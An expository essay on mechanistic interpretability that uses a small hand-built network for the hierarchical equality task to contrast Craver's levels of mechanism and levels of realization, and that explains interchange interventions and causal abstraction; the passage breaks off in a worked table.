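# Levels of abstraction and levels of mechanism in the claim that a neural network implements an algorithm

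## What it means to say that a network implements an algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability studies the inner workings of trained neural networks. Researchers in the field often say that a network implements an algorithm, meaning that it gives the same answers as some short, readable procedure and reaches them through the same intermediate steps. To test this claim, they change values inside the network and check whether the output changes as the procedure predicts. A successful test shows that the network corresponds to the algorithm, but it could do so in more than one way. Pieces of the network might be the parts that make up a step of the algorithm, or the step might be a less detailed description of those same pieces. The philosopher Carl Craver, who writes about explanation in neuroscience, distinguishes these two relations.

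### The task and its algorithm

A common example is the hierarchical equality task. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation in the first pair (same or different) also holds in the second. The answer is yes for two circles followed by two squares, because both pairs match. It is also yes for a circle and a square followed by a square and a circle, because both pairs mismatch. The answer is no for two circles followed by a circle and a square.

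The psychologist David Premack introduced a version of the task in 1983, and it has since served as a test of abstract thought. Geiger, Harding and Icard report in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while pigeons and other primates have not. Two-year-old children manage it only with symbolic help. Some researchers concluded that the task needs a symbolic architecture and that neural networks would not generalize correctly on it.

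The obvious algorithm compares the first pair, compares the second pair, then compares the two results. If there are only two kinds of object, say circle = 0 and square = 1, each comparison is an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

| First input | Second input | XNOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Call the four objects A1 to A4. The algorithm is then:

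- B1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- B2 = XNOR(A3, A4)
- C = XNOR(B1, B2)

C = 1 means yes. For two circles and two squares the inputs are 0, 0, 1, 1, so B1 = 1, B2 = 1 and C = 1.

A network could give the right answers without using this algorithm. With two kinds of object, it could count the squares and output yes whenever the count is even. That gives the correct answer on all sixteen inputs without determining whether the first pair matches. So anyone who claims that a network computes B1 has to look inside it.

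### Units, weights and activations

A neural network consists of units, each of which holds a number, called its activation, that depends on the input. A unit computes its activation by multiplying the activations of earlier units by fixed numbers called weights, adding up the results and applying a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into 0. Training usually sets the weights by adjusting them gradually until the outputs are right, and nobody chooses them with an algorithm in mind. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) remark in *Causal Abstraction* that the weights of a network trained on hierarchical equality give no insight into whether it implements the three-step algorithm.

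For a first look it helps to have a network whose weights someone did pick. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe one with thirteen units: four inputs X1 to X4, two rows of four hidden units, and one output Y. The first hidden row computes

$$H_1 = \max(0, X_1 - X_2), \quad H_2 = \max(0, X_2 - X_1),$$

and H3 and H4 do the same for X3 and X4. If the first two inputs are equal, H1 and H2 are both 0. If the inputs differ, one of the two units is 1 and the other is 0. Write *s* for H1 + H2 and *t* for H3 + H4. The second hidden row and the output unit together compute

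$$Y = \max(0, |s - t| - 0.99(s + t)).$$

Y = 0 counts as yes and anything above 0 as no. Two matching pairs give *s* = *t* = 0 and so Y = 0. Two mismatching pairs give *s* = *t* = 1, the sum is −1.98, and Y is again 0. One of each gives 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, a no. (The minus sign in front of 0.99 matters. With a plus sign, two mismatching pairs would give 1.98 and the wrong answer.)

### Swapping activations

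Researchers compare the network with the algorithm by treating both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. The network is the low-level model, with thirteen variables, and the algorithm is the high-level model, with seven (A1 to A4, B1, B2 and C). An intervention fixes a variable at a chosen value, overriding its rule, while the variables downstream still follow their own rules. On input 0, 0, 0, 1, the algorithm gives B2 = 0 and C = 0. If an intervention fixes B2 at 1 on the same input, C becomes 1.

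In an interchange intervention, the chosen value comes from another run of the same model. The experimenter runs the model on one input, the base, but sets some of the variables to the values they take on a second input, the source. Many papers call this activation patching when the model is a neural network. The experimenter does the swap in both models and compares the outputs.

One hypothesis is that H1 and H2 together correspond to B1, with B1 = 1 when the two units are equal. With 0, 0, 1, 1 as the base and 1, 0, 1, 1 as the source, the swap in the algorithm changes B1 from 1 to 0, which changes C from 1 to 0. In the network, the swap changes H1 and H2 from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Now *s* = 1 and *t* = 0, so Y rises from 0 to 0.01 and the answer changes from yes to no, matching the change in C.

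A swap can also be informative when the algorithm predicts no change. With 1, 0, 1, 1 as the base and 0, 1, 1, 1 as the source, B1 is 0 in both runs, so C should not change. The activations do change, from (1, 0) to (0, 1), because the two units encode which object had the larger number. But *s* is 1 either way, and Y stays at 0.01. The units encode a detail that B1 leaves out, but it doesn't affect the output.

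Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. The small network has 16 possible inputs, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 ways to pair a base with a source when swapping B1. The accuracy is 100% because the second hidden row receives only the sum of H1 and H2, and that sum depends only on whether the first pair matches. The number of combinations grows quickly with the size of the task. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also work through a version with three shapes, which has 81 inputs, 6,561 pairings of a base with one source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources.

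If base and source are always the same input, the swap does nothing, and the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task. It can detect something new only when the two inputs differ. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that classifies every input correctly but still fails this test. The task is logical AND, and the proposed algorithm copies each input into a separate variable, V1 or V2, and then combines the two. The network has two hidden units with activations 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂, and it outputs "true" when they add up to more than 1.8. Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and the source's value replaces the base's value in both V1 and the first hidden unit. The algorithm then outputs "true", but the network's sum is 0.60 + 0.94 =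 1.54, so it outputs "false". Each hidden unit mixes the two inputs, so neither can stand in for V1 on its own.

The same paper also trained a network on hierarchical equality and reported 100% accuracy for the three-step algorithm, but only after re-describing the hidden units in new variables, which raises its own problems. The paper concluded that the network "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm".

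*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this approach "what-then-where" because one picks an algorithm first, then searches for it among the activations. The paper interprets a perfect score as meaning that all possible interventions have the same effect in both models. Taken literally, "all possible" claims too much, because a swap only inserts activations that some real input produces. No swap in the small network sets H1 to 7, or sets both H1 and H2 to 1, so the score does not measure the effects of those interventions.

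### Mutual manipulability

Biologists intervened on parts of a system to study the whole long before anyone did this to neural networks, and philosophers of science have tried to say what such experiments establish. The best-known proposal, from Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007), is a test for constitutive relevance, the relation between what a component does and the behaviour of the whole that it helps to make up. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, by Craver, Glennan and Povich, restates the test, called mutual manipulability, as three conditions: the candidate is a part of the whole, some change to the part's activity changes the behaviour of the whole, and some change to the behaviour of the whole changes the part's activity.

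Their example is a roundworm that backs up when something touches its head. In two bottom-up experiments, researchers manipulate a particular sensory neuron. If they silence it and tap the head, the worm fails to reverse. If they stimulate it with an artificial current, the worm reverses without a tap. In the top-down experiment, they tap the head and record from the neuron, which fires as the worm backs up. Together, the results justify calling the neuron a component of the mechanism for reversing.

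The test requires both directions. Blood flow in the brain rises while someone performs a mental task, so it passes the top-down half. But preventing the rise does not stop the person from doing the task, so Craver excludes it from the mechanism. According to Craver, Glennan and Povich, passing the test is sufficient but not necessary for being part of a mechanism. Removing one kidney may change nothing because the other compensates, yet both kidneys help regulate the blood.

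The third condition has a well-known difficulty. The test relied on clean interventions, which change one thing without changing the other by a separate route. But no one can change the behaviour of a whole without changing something in its parts. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) therefore holds that a clean top-down intervention is impossible. Craver and his colleagues had already revised the test in response to this difficulty. In the new version, the experimenter never intervenes on the whole as such. She starts the process at its input (the tap), then checks that the part becomes active and that the usual output follows. A matching condition also requires the activity she induces or blocks from below to be the same kind as the activity she records from above, and in an overlapping range.

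Baumgartner and Casini object that tapping the worm changes the input but not the phenomenon, which is the way inputs lead to outputs. Changing the phenomenon would require rewiring the worm. On their reading, the revised test finds only causes lying between input and output, and no longer tests for the special relation between part and whole. The dispute continues. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, starts from the same difficulty and examines two proposals for avoiding it.

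Interchange interventions look a lot like these experiments. Swapping H1 and H2 changes the network's answer, which is the bottom-up half. Feeding in a different first pair changes H1 and H2 along with the answer, which is the top-down half of the revised version. The matching condition also seems to be met automatically, because the inserted activations are ones the network produces by itself on other inputs. The swaps do not establish the first condition, so the experimenter has to know already what is a part of what.

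### Two questions about a successful test

H1 and H2 are plainly parts of the network, but it is much less clear how they relate to B1. They might be the parts that make up B1, as the firing of neurons makes up the worm's reversal, or they might realize it. Realization is a relation between two properties of one thing, where the higher property cannot differ unless the lower one does. If H1 and H2 realize B1, then "H1 and H2 are equal" and "B1 is 1" describe the same state of the network, the second in less detail. Craver speaks of levels of mechanism when parts make up a whole, and of levels of realization when one property realizes another. Craver, Tabery and Illari (2024) warn in *Notes to Mechanisms in Science* that claims about levels of mechanism do not carry over to other notions of level.

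The other question is what kind of explanation the finding provides. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes a mechanistic explanation as one that identifies the parts of a system, how they act on one another and how their organization produces the behaviour. The paper contrasts this with merely re-describing the behaviour, and presents interventions on networks as a way to get a mechanistic explanation. A functional analysis explains a capacity by simpler capacities and their order, but doesn't identify the parts that have them. "Compare the first pair, compare the second, compare the results" is an explanation of this kind.

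A heart valve is a component of the heart that opens and closes as the heart pumps. Jamming the valve open impairs the pumping, and making the heart beat faster makes the valve move faster. The valve's movement is one of several contributions to the pumping, along with the squeezing of the muscle, rather than the pumping itself described in more detail.

Suppose a program checks whether two numbers are equal and stores the result in a variable called *same*. On the chip, a high voltage in one memory cell counts as 1 and a low voltage as 0. Here, too, influence seems to run both ways. Forcing the voltage up sets *same* to 1, and running the program on unequal numbers sets *same* to 0 and leaves the voltage low. But given how the chip works, a high voltage in that cell is all there is to *same* being 1, rather than one contribution among several. The voltage can drift a little without changing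 the variable, but the variable can't change without a change in the voltage. So an experimenter who finds dependence in both directions may be looking at a part and a whole, as in the heart, or at one thing under two descriptions, as on the chip.

The explanations differ as well. A cardiologist explains pumping by describing where the valve sits, what pushes it open and what would happen if it leaked. The program's listing puts the comparison before the storing, and that description stays true on a chip of another design. An engineer could draw the chip's parts, but someone who had only the listing could not tell which part to replace if the comparison started to fail.

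## Craver's distinction between levels of mechanism and levels of realization

People might call both the heart valve and the voltage in the memory cell "lower-level", though they are lower in different senses. In *Levels* (2015), Craver argues that scientists and philosophers use "level" for many different rankings, and that applying a conclusion about one ranking to another causes confusion.

### Three questions about any ranking

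Craver identifies which ranking someone has in mind by asking what kind of item it sorts, what relation puts one item above another, and what puts two items on the same level. These questions are easy to answer for a ranking by size. It sorts objects, bigger objects are higher, and a puffin and a porcupine share a level because they are about equally big. For other rankings, the last question has no good answer.

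| Kind of level | What it ranks | What makes one item higher | What puts two items on one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Objects | It is bigger | Similar size |
| Mechanism | The activity of a whole and the activities of its parts | The lower activity is a relevant part of the higher one | No positive rule; within one mechanism, two activities are not on different levels if neither is part of the other |
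| Realization | Properties of one thing | The higher property cannot differ unless the lower one does | No general rule |
| Abstraction | Descriptions of one thing | The higher description leaves out more detail | About the same amount of detail |

Craver answers all three questions for size and mechanism, though for mechanism he only partly answers the question about sharing a level. For realization, he gives the items and the relation. He only lists abstraction as one of the kinds of level in use, so the last row extends his scheme.

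### Levels of mechanism

Suppose a whole, S, and one of its parts, X, each do something. On Craver's definition, X's activity is at a lower level of mechanism than S's activity if and only if it is a relevant spatiotemporal part of S's activity. "Spatiotemporal" means that X takes up some of the space S occupies and acts during some of the time S acts. "Relevant" means that X's activity contributes to what S does. When a pool player takes a shot, the muscles of his arm contribute to it. His hair is also part of him, but it doesn't contribute to the shot, so it isn't at any level of that mechanism. Likewise, a unit whose outgoing weights were all zero would be part of a neural network but not a component of anything the network does.

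Craver's main example is an animal learning its way through a maze. At the top level, the whole spatial memory system performs this task. One component is the hippocampus, a brain region that researchers think forms a map of the maze. Synapses, the junctions between neurons, partly explain the map. Rapid, repeated stimulation can leave a synapse transmitting more strongly, a process called long-term potentiation. One level further down, NMDA receptors, proteins in the membrane of the receiving neuron, contribute to the potentiation by opening. Researchers can continue into the chemistry of the receptor.

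Levels of mechanism are local, because each step down goes from a particular activity to the things that contribute to it. By contrast, Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam in 1958 divided the whole world into six layers, from elementary particles up to societies, and assigned a science to each. On Craver's account, it makes no sense to ask whether the hippocampus is above or below a filtering unit in the kidney, because neither is part of the other. Even "cells are at a lower level than organs" fails as a general claim, since a cell in the hippocampus contributes nothing to the kidney's work. The same cell may also contribute to one activity of the hippocampus but not to another, and it is then at a lower level than only the first. So "one level down" in a neural network has to mean one level down from some particular thing the network does.

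### Aggregates and organized wholes

Craver takes from the philosopher William Wimsatt a contrast between aggregates, whose parts simply add up, and organized wholes, in which the arrangement of the parts matters. Adding or removing parts changes an aggregate property proportionally, while rearranging them leaves it the same. The mass of a hippocampus is close to an aggregate property. Reshaping the hippocampus's cells into a bust would not change their total mass, but the bust could not process information about a maze.

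The parts of a mechanism interact, and what the whole can do depends on where they are, when they act and what they act on. This organization can be simple. *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence* (Povich and Craver, 2017) gives the example of two stacked toothpicks, which together can catapult a raisin, though neither can alone.

The small network from the equality task has both kinds of property. The sum *s* = H1 + H2 is an aggregate, so exchanging the two units would not change it. The network's answer depends on organization. Suppose the second hidden row received H1 + H3 and H2 + H4 instead of H1 + H2 and H3 + H4. For a square and a circle followed by a square and a circle, the activations of H1 to H4 are 1, 0, 1, 0. The original sums are 1 and 1, so Y = 0 and the network correctly answers yes. The rewired sums are 2 and 0, so Y = 2 − 1.98 = 0.02 and the network answers no, even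 though the first hidden row has the same units with the same activations.

Aggregates and mechanisms both relate parts to wholes, and Povich and Craver treat an aggregate as the limiting case of a mechanism, in which the parts have no organization. Many real systems combine the two. So H1 and H2 can be parts of a whole even though *s* is a plain sum.

### Levels of realization

When one property realizes another, as the high voltage realizes *same* being 1, philosophers say the higher property supervenes on the lower, meaning that the higher cannot differ unless the lower does.

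Craver places David Marr's three levels among the levels of realization. Marr, who built computational models of vision, argued in *Vision* (1982) that neuroscientists should study more than the brain's hardware. A computational account of a system describes what it computes and why. An algorithmic account describes the representations it uses and the steps it takes, and a hardware account describes its physical parts and how they operate. For the equality-checking program on a chip, the computational account would describe the task of telling whether two numbers are equal, the algorithmic account would describe the sequence of comparing and storing, and the hardware account would describe the circuits and their voltages.

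On Craver's reading, the hardware realizes the algorithm, which in the right context realizes the computation. All three accounts describe the same system as a whole. The hippocampus is located inside the animal and works alongside other brain regions, but an algorithm is not located inside a computation, is not a stage of it, and does not work alongside other parts to bring it about. So the algorithm is at a lower level of realization than the computation, but not at a lower level of mechanism. Other philosophers dispute whether a computational description could also be a level of mechanism.

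An algorithm has parts of its own. Comparing the first pair is one step of the three-step algorithm for the equality task, and it takes up part of any run. In one machine at one moment, the step and the hardware can therefore both be called lower than the algorithm, the step because it is part of the algorithm and the hardware because it realizes the algorithm.

The phrase "in the right context" matters because, as Craver points out, an algorithm for subtraction can implement division. Suppose a machine subtracts 1 from 2 and gets 1. If the numbers are base-10 logarithms, it has divided 100 by 10 and got 10. Two machines with identical insides could therefore perform different computations. The computation still supervenes on a lower-level property, but that property has to include how the machine's surroundings use its numbers.

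Craver speaks of realization rather than identity between higher and lower properties. Povich and Craver explain the difficulty with identity using a rook in a chess game. If the plastic piece goes missing and the players replace it with a biscuit, the game continues with the same rook but a different object. The conditions for remaining the same rook differ from the conditions for remaining the same piece of plastic, so it is unclear what an identity claim would mean. They prefer to say that the organized activity of the parts "exhaustively" constitutes the activity of the whole at a given time.

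### One part and all the parts together

The two kinds of level are easiest to confuse in descriptions of a mechanism, because a mechanism involves both relations. Each part is a component of the whole, while the parts together, organized and interacting as they do, realize the whole's behaviour.

Povich and Craver illustrate the second relation with a mousetrap. Once the trigger has gone down, the catch has slid and the bar has completed its arc, the trap has fired. Nobody can coherently imagine all of those steps happening without the trap firing. "The trap fired" and the full account of the moving parts describe the same event. The sliding of the catch is only part of that event, and it could have happened in a jammed trap that never fired.

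They reserve the phrase "mechanistic level" for the relation between the whole and each individual part. Craver marks the same difference by saying that components *compose* the behaviour of a mechanism, while the components with all their activities and organization jointly *constitute* it. He calls the relation between the whole and its organized parts micro-realization.

The supervenience test distinguishes realizers from components in the small network. H1 is 0 both for two circles followed by two squares and for two circles followed by a circle and a square, but the network answers yes to the first sequence and no to the second. Since the answer can differ while H1 stays the same, H1 does not realize the network's answering and is at most a component. If every unit and connection stays the same, however, the answer must stay the same too.

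Whether the pair H1 and H2 counts as a part or a realizer depends on which whole is being considered. The pair is one part among others relative to the network's answer. But if the whole is the pair itself, and the property in question is, for example, whether its two activations are equal, then H1 and H2 are all the parts there are, so together they realize that property.

### Gillett's dimensioned realization

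The philosopher Carl Gillett calls the standard view of realization "flat". He says it requires that the realized and realizing properties belong to the same individual, and that the realizing property contribute causal powers that match those of the realized one. Gillett rejects the first requirement. Polger and Shapiro set out his view in *Understanding the Dimensions of Realization* (2008) in order to criticize it.

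He objects that diamonds meet neither condition. A diamond is hard because of how its carbon atoms align and bond, but these are relations among the atoms rather than properties of the diamond, and no single atom has the powers that hardness gives the diamond. Gillett therefore offers a "dimensioned" account. Properties or relations F₁ to Fₙ realize a property G in an individual if the individual has the powers that define G in virtue of the powers that F₁ to Fₙ contribute to it or to its constituents, and not the other way round. Gillett (2010), in *Moving beyond the subset model of Realization*, also argues against a flat account on which the realized property's powers are a subset of the realizer's. He thinks it fails to describe how some properties make up others in mechanistic explanations.

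Craver's contrast is harder to state in Gillett's usage, where making up a variable is one way of realizing it. "The units make up the variable" and "the units realize the variable" are then no longer rival claims. Povich and Craver suggest that their relation between a part and a whole corresponds roughly to dimensioned realization, and their relation between two descriptions of the whole to flat realization. The match is only rough because Craver's part-whole relation holds between the whole and each component separately, while Gillett's atoms realize hardness only as a group. Gillett's usage therefore keeps the difference between one part and all the parts, but it drops the requirement that one thing has both properties. Anyone who uses "realize" in his sense has to ask separately whether one thing has both.

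Polger and Shapiro's first objection concerns multiple realization, the idea that one property can have different realizers in different things, as pain might in humans and octopuses. Gillett defines realization for property instances, such as the hardness of this particular diamond. An instance occurs only once, so it can't recur with a different realizer, but philosophers introduced realization largely to explain how properties can have different realizers. Gillett's account may be repairable, since one could call a type of property multiply realized when its instances have different realizers.

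Their other main objection is that the dimensioned account treats different relations as the same. Grains of sand contribute to a pile differently from how a corkscrew's lever and screw contribute to pulling a cork. Calling both "realization" hides Wimsatt's contrast between aggregates and organized wholes. Polger and Shapiro prefer to say that a concrete physical thing realizes a property by playing the role that defines that property. This departs from Craver's wording, in which properties realize properties, but keeps his requirement that a single thing has both the realizing and the realized property.

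### Abstraction

A level of abstraction is the amount of detail people choose to include in a description. Realization is a relation between properties that holds whether or not anyone describes them.

Abstraction and realization often go together. "The voltage is high" omits the exact figure given in "the voltage is 3.1 volts", and being high supervenes on the exact voltage. Craver refers to "Marr's views about levels of abstraction" early in his essay and later describes Marr's levels as levels of realization. In his conference abstract *Defending Levels* (2022), he groups Marr's levels with ways of describing a system from different vantage points.

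But an abstract description can be false, and then no property of the system corresponds to it. We therefore can't tell from how abstract a description is whether the network has the property it mentions. Suppose one person says that the small network compares pairs, and another says that it counts squares and answers yes when the count is even. The two descriptions are about equally detailed, but the second is false. H1 and H2 are both 0 for a pair of circles and for a pair of squares, so the first hidden row does not preserve the count.

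A description can also become more abstract without moving from a part to the whole. "A flap opens" is less detailed than a surgeon's account of a heart valve, but both describe the valve rather than the heart's pumping. Sometimes the higher of Marr's levels requires information that the lower one lacks. For example, deleting detail from "it subtracts" cannot produce "it divides", because the second description depends on the fact that the numbers stand for logarithms.

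### Why neither relation is causal

Things of very different sizes can affect each other causally. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, give the example of viruses that infect elephants. Levels of control, such as the ranks of an army, depend on causation, since a major directs a corporal. But Craver and Bechtel argue that the relation between a whole and its parts is different, and that calling it causal would stretch the concept of causation too far.

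One reason to doubt that a whole mechanism causes what its parts do is that most theories of causation require cause and effect to be wholly distinct. In the philosopher David Lewis's example, speaking a whole sentence does not cause speaking its first half. Long-term potentiation likewise includes the opening of NMDA receptors, so it can't be a separate event that causes them to open. Timing is also a problem, because if the part acts as it does only because of the whole, and the whole acts as it does at the same moment only because of the part, each must act before the other can. Causation also usually runs one way (a virus causes spots, but not the reverse), whereas parts and wholes depend on each other.

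Constitution explains this mutual dependence without any extra causes. A change in the parts is already a change in the whole, and the whole can't change unless some of its parts do. In the eye, light alters the molecule rhodopsin, which starts a series of chemical changes, each causing the next, that ends in an electrical signal. This series is part of the eye's conversion of light into nerve signals, rather than a cause of it. Craver and Bechtel call such combinations of causation within a level and constitution between levels "mechanistically mediated effects".

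Craver traces statements like "spark plugs make an engine run" to an ambiguity. For example, "long-term potentiation" can refer to the strengthened synapse at the end or to the whole process, from the first stimulation to that result. The opening of the receptors causes the strengthened synapse but not the whole process, because it is one of the stages. An experimenter who opened the receptors directly would strengthen the synapse without the earlier stages, so she would cause only the later part of the process.

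The same applies to swapping activations. When an experimenter changes H1 and H2 and the output Y changes, she has found that earlier units causally affect later ones. But the activity of H1 and H2 is a stage of the process that runs from the inputs to the answer, so she has not found that they cause that process.

Realization leaves even less room for causation between levels. The same thing has both the higher and the lower property, and the higher can't change unless the lower does. Craver grants that the lower can sometimes change alone, but he sees no way for the higher to affect the lower. A realized property can still affect other things. In an example from Povich and Craver, a neuron's electrical pulse triggers the release of a chemical messenger, and the exact arrangement of ions behind the pulse matters only through its effect on the voltage.

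Craver and Bechtel concede that none of their arguments is decisive. Amin disputes their conclusion in *The Philosopher's Error*, arguing that a whole can have relations other than constitution, so being made up of parts does not prevent it from constraining them.

### Eliminativism about levels

Some philosophers would rather stop talking about levels. Eronen (2013), in *No Levels, No Problems*, objects that Craver and Bechtel have no plausible criterion for when two things are on the same level. They seem to need one, because they confine causation to single levels. The philosopher Lindley Darden raised a related puzzle, which the small network can illustrate. If we treat the pairs H1–H2 and H3–H4 as two components, they share a level on Craver's partial rule, because neither is part of the other. H1 and the pair H3–H4 share a level for the same reason. But H1 is part of the pair H1–H2,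 so those two are on different levels.

Craver replies that this is a problem only for someone who expects a unique answer to whether two things share a level, and he considers such answers unimportant. Eronen would instead describe explanations in terms of composition and scale. In *Levels of Organization*, Eronen (2015) continues the criticism and proposes a deflationary account. Povich and Craver acknowledge that some readers think their view already abandons levels, but they see it as keeping only the useful core of the ordinary notion.

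*What's to Gain by Letting Go of Levels* (2022) explores dropping the term "level" in science and philosophy except for a few narrow uses. In *Defending Levels*, Craver calls eliminativism about levels an over-reaction to a real problem, which is that people slide from one sense of "level" to another. He proposes keeping the useful senses and asking the three questions of each.

Eronen's criticism applies most strongly to the idea that things can share a level of mechanism. It is much weaker against the definition of a lower level, which relies only on parts, wholes and relevance. Because Eronen keeps the notion of composition, a researcher who agreed with him could still ask whether H1 and H2 compose B1 or realize it.

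## How causal abstraction matches a network to an algorithm

H1 and H2 must correspond to B1, whether they compose it or realize it. So far, "correspond" has only meant that a swap in the network and a swap in the algorithm led to the same answer. The theory of causal abstraction defines the word more strictly. It compares a detailed causal model with a simpler one and defines when the simpler model correctly describes the detailed one, including the effects of interventions.

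### Exact transformation

The broadest definition in the theory is exact transformation, which Rubenstein and colleagues introduced in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). Geiger, Harding and Icard write it as

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}).$$

Read aloud, this is "tau of the run of L under i equals the run of H under omega of i". The symbols mean the following:

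- $\mathcal{L}$ is the low-level model, here the network.
- $i$ is an intervention on the network, such as fixing H3 at 1 and H4 at 0, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the network with that intervention in place.
- Run gives the value that every variable ends up with, so $\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)$ is a list of thirteen numbers.
- $\tau$ (tau) converts a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, which is a list of seven values.
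- $\omega$ (omega) converts an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm, such as fixing B2 at 0.
- $\mathcal{H}$ is the high-level model, here the algorithm, and $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ is the algorithm with the converted intervention in place.

The equation must hold for every intervention in a chosen set. Inputs count as interventions because feeding in 1, 0, 1, 1 fixes X1 through X4 at those values.

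Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe the equation as two ways to reach the same result. An experimenter can intervene on the network, let it run and convert the resulting state into the algorithm's terms, or she can convert the intervention first and then run the algorithm. If the algorithm is an exact transformation of the network, both methods produce the same high-level state. Interchange intervention accuracy measures less than this, because it compares only the outputs, while the equation compares the values of all seven variables.

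$\tau$ may be undefined for some states and $\omega$ for some interventions, but $\tau$ must reach every high-level state and $\omega$ every high-level intervention under consideration. $\omega$ must also respect the order of interventions. If an experimenter fixes H1 and H2, and then fixes H3 and H4 as well, the counterpart of the larger intervention must include everything in the counterpart of the smaller one.

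Beckers and Halpern illustrate the definition with an election. Ninety-nine people vote for or against a proposition, and the campaign can run one, both or neither of two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each voter. The high-level model sorts the voters into three groups of 33 who respond to the advertisements in the same way, and keeps only each group's total and the winner. If the allowed interventions are those on the advertisements, the high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one. But fixing the vote of voter 3 doesn't fix the group's total, which still depends on the other 32 people, so no high-level intervention clearly corresponds to it. The relation between the two models therefore depends on which interventions one allows.

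### Why Beckers and Halpern wanted something stricter

Rubenstein and colleagues gave no criterion for choosing among the many exact transformations a model can have. Beckers and Halpern call the definition of an exact transformation "far too broad".

One objection is that the original definition, which applies to models with random inputs, requires only that the two routes give the same probabilities. If U is a fair coin toss, a model in which Y copies U and one in which Y reverses U give Y the same probabilities but disagree on every toss. This objection matters less for the networks discussed here, which are deterministic once the input is fixed.

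The other reason, which also applies to networks, is that the definition allows people to choose $\omega$ separately from $\tau$, so they can pair interventions in a way that hides real differences between the models. Beckers and Halpern therefore tighten the definition in steps. They first require the match to hold case by case instead of on average. Then they require the mapping between states ($\tau$) to determine the mapping between interventions ($\omega$). Next, they require the high-level model to allow all interventions on its variables, rather than a selected few. Finally, they require each high-level variable to have a separate set of low-level variables. The result is constructive abstraction, which they expect to be the most useful version in practice.

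Beckers and Halpern also conjectured that the final requirement, constructiveness, adds little. According to *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), the conjecture is roughly that a high-level model which handles all interventions on its variables must already be constructive. Exact transformation alone is weaker, as Beckers and Halpern show with examples that are exact but not constructive.

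### Constructive abstraction

To show that an algorithm is a constructive abstraction of a network, a researcher first needs an alignment. She sorts the network's variables into cells that don't overlap, one for each variable of the algorithm, and puts any variables she doesn't need into a leftover cell. For each cell except the leftover one, she gives a map from the values of the network variables in it to the values of the matching algorithm variable. Together the maps give $\tau$, and they also determine $\omega$. If the equation holds for all interventions on whole cells, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

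Geiger, Harding and Icard use this alignment for the thirteen-unit network, where G1 to G4 stand for the second row of hidden units:

| Variable of the algorithm | Cell of the network | Map |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3, A4 | X1, X2, X3, X4, one each | Keep the value |
| B1 | H1 and H2 | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| B2 | H3 and H4 | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| C | Y | 1 if Y is 0 or less, otherwise 0 |
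| None | G1, G2, G3, G4 | None |

An intervention on H1 alone has no counterpart, for the same reason that an intervention on voter 3 has none. If an experimenter fixes H1 at 0, the pair can still be (0, 0) or (0, 1), so B1 can still be 1 or 0.

A map can merge values only if they have the same effects. Beckers and Halpern warn against replacing three variables with their sum when settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. In the small network, (1, 0) and (0, 1) can both count as B1 = 0 because they have the same effect on the rest of the network. But a map that only checked whether H1 is 0 would merge (0, 0) with (0, 1). When the second pair matches, the network outputs yes for (0, 0) and no for (0, 1), so no rule for C could be right in both cases.

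Averages raise the same problem. Suppose Y₁ = 2X₁ + X₂ and Y₂ = X₁ + 2X₂. X₁ and X₂ each contribute three times their value to the sum of the Ys, so the average of the Ys is always three times the average of the Xs. The Ys average 6 whether the Xs are 4 and 0 or 2 and 2. If Y₂ were X₁ + X₂, the Ys would average 6 in the first case and 5 in the second, and a model that kept only the averages would fail. Beckers and Halpern work through the general case, which Rubenstein and colleagues had used to show how a model of many small variables can become a model of a few large ones.

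### A successful match

Each unit in the second hidden row depends on *s* = H1 + H2, on *t* = H3 + H4, or on both:

- G1 = max(0, *s* − *t*)
- G2 = max(0, *t* − *s*)
- G3 = *s*
- G4 = *t*

The output is Y = max(0, G1 + G2 − 0.99·G3 − 0.99·G4). G1 and G2 add up to the distance between *s* and *t*, which gives the formula for Y used earlier. The paper prints the last two weights as 0.99 without the minus sign, but both terms are negative in the formula that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give for a larger version of the network.

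For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair differs and the second matches, so the first hidden row is (1, 0, 0, 0). That makes *s* = 1 and *t* = 0, and the second hidden row is (1, 0, 1, 0). The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which the map for Y converts to C = 0. The algorithm also gives B1 = 0, B2 = 1 and C = 0.

With 0, 0, 1, 0 as the source, the second pair differs, so H3 = 1 and H4 = 0. Copying those two values into the first run changes the first hidden row to (1, 0, 1, 0). Then *s* and *t* are both 1, the second hidden row is (0, 0, 1, 1), and the sum for Y is −1.98, so Y = 0 and C = 1. In the algorithm, the source gives B2 = 0. Fixing B2 at 0 in a run where B1 is already 0 also makes C = 1.

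| Run | H1–H4 | G1–G4 | Y | B1, B2, C converted from the network | B1, B2, C in the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
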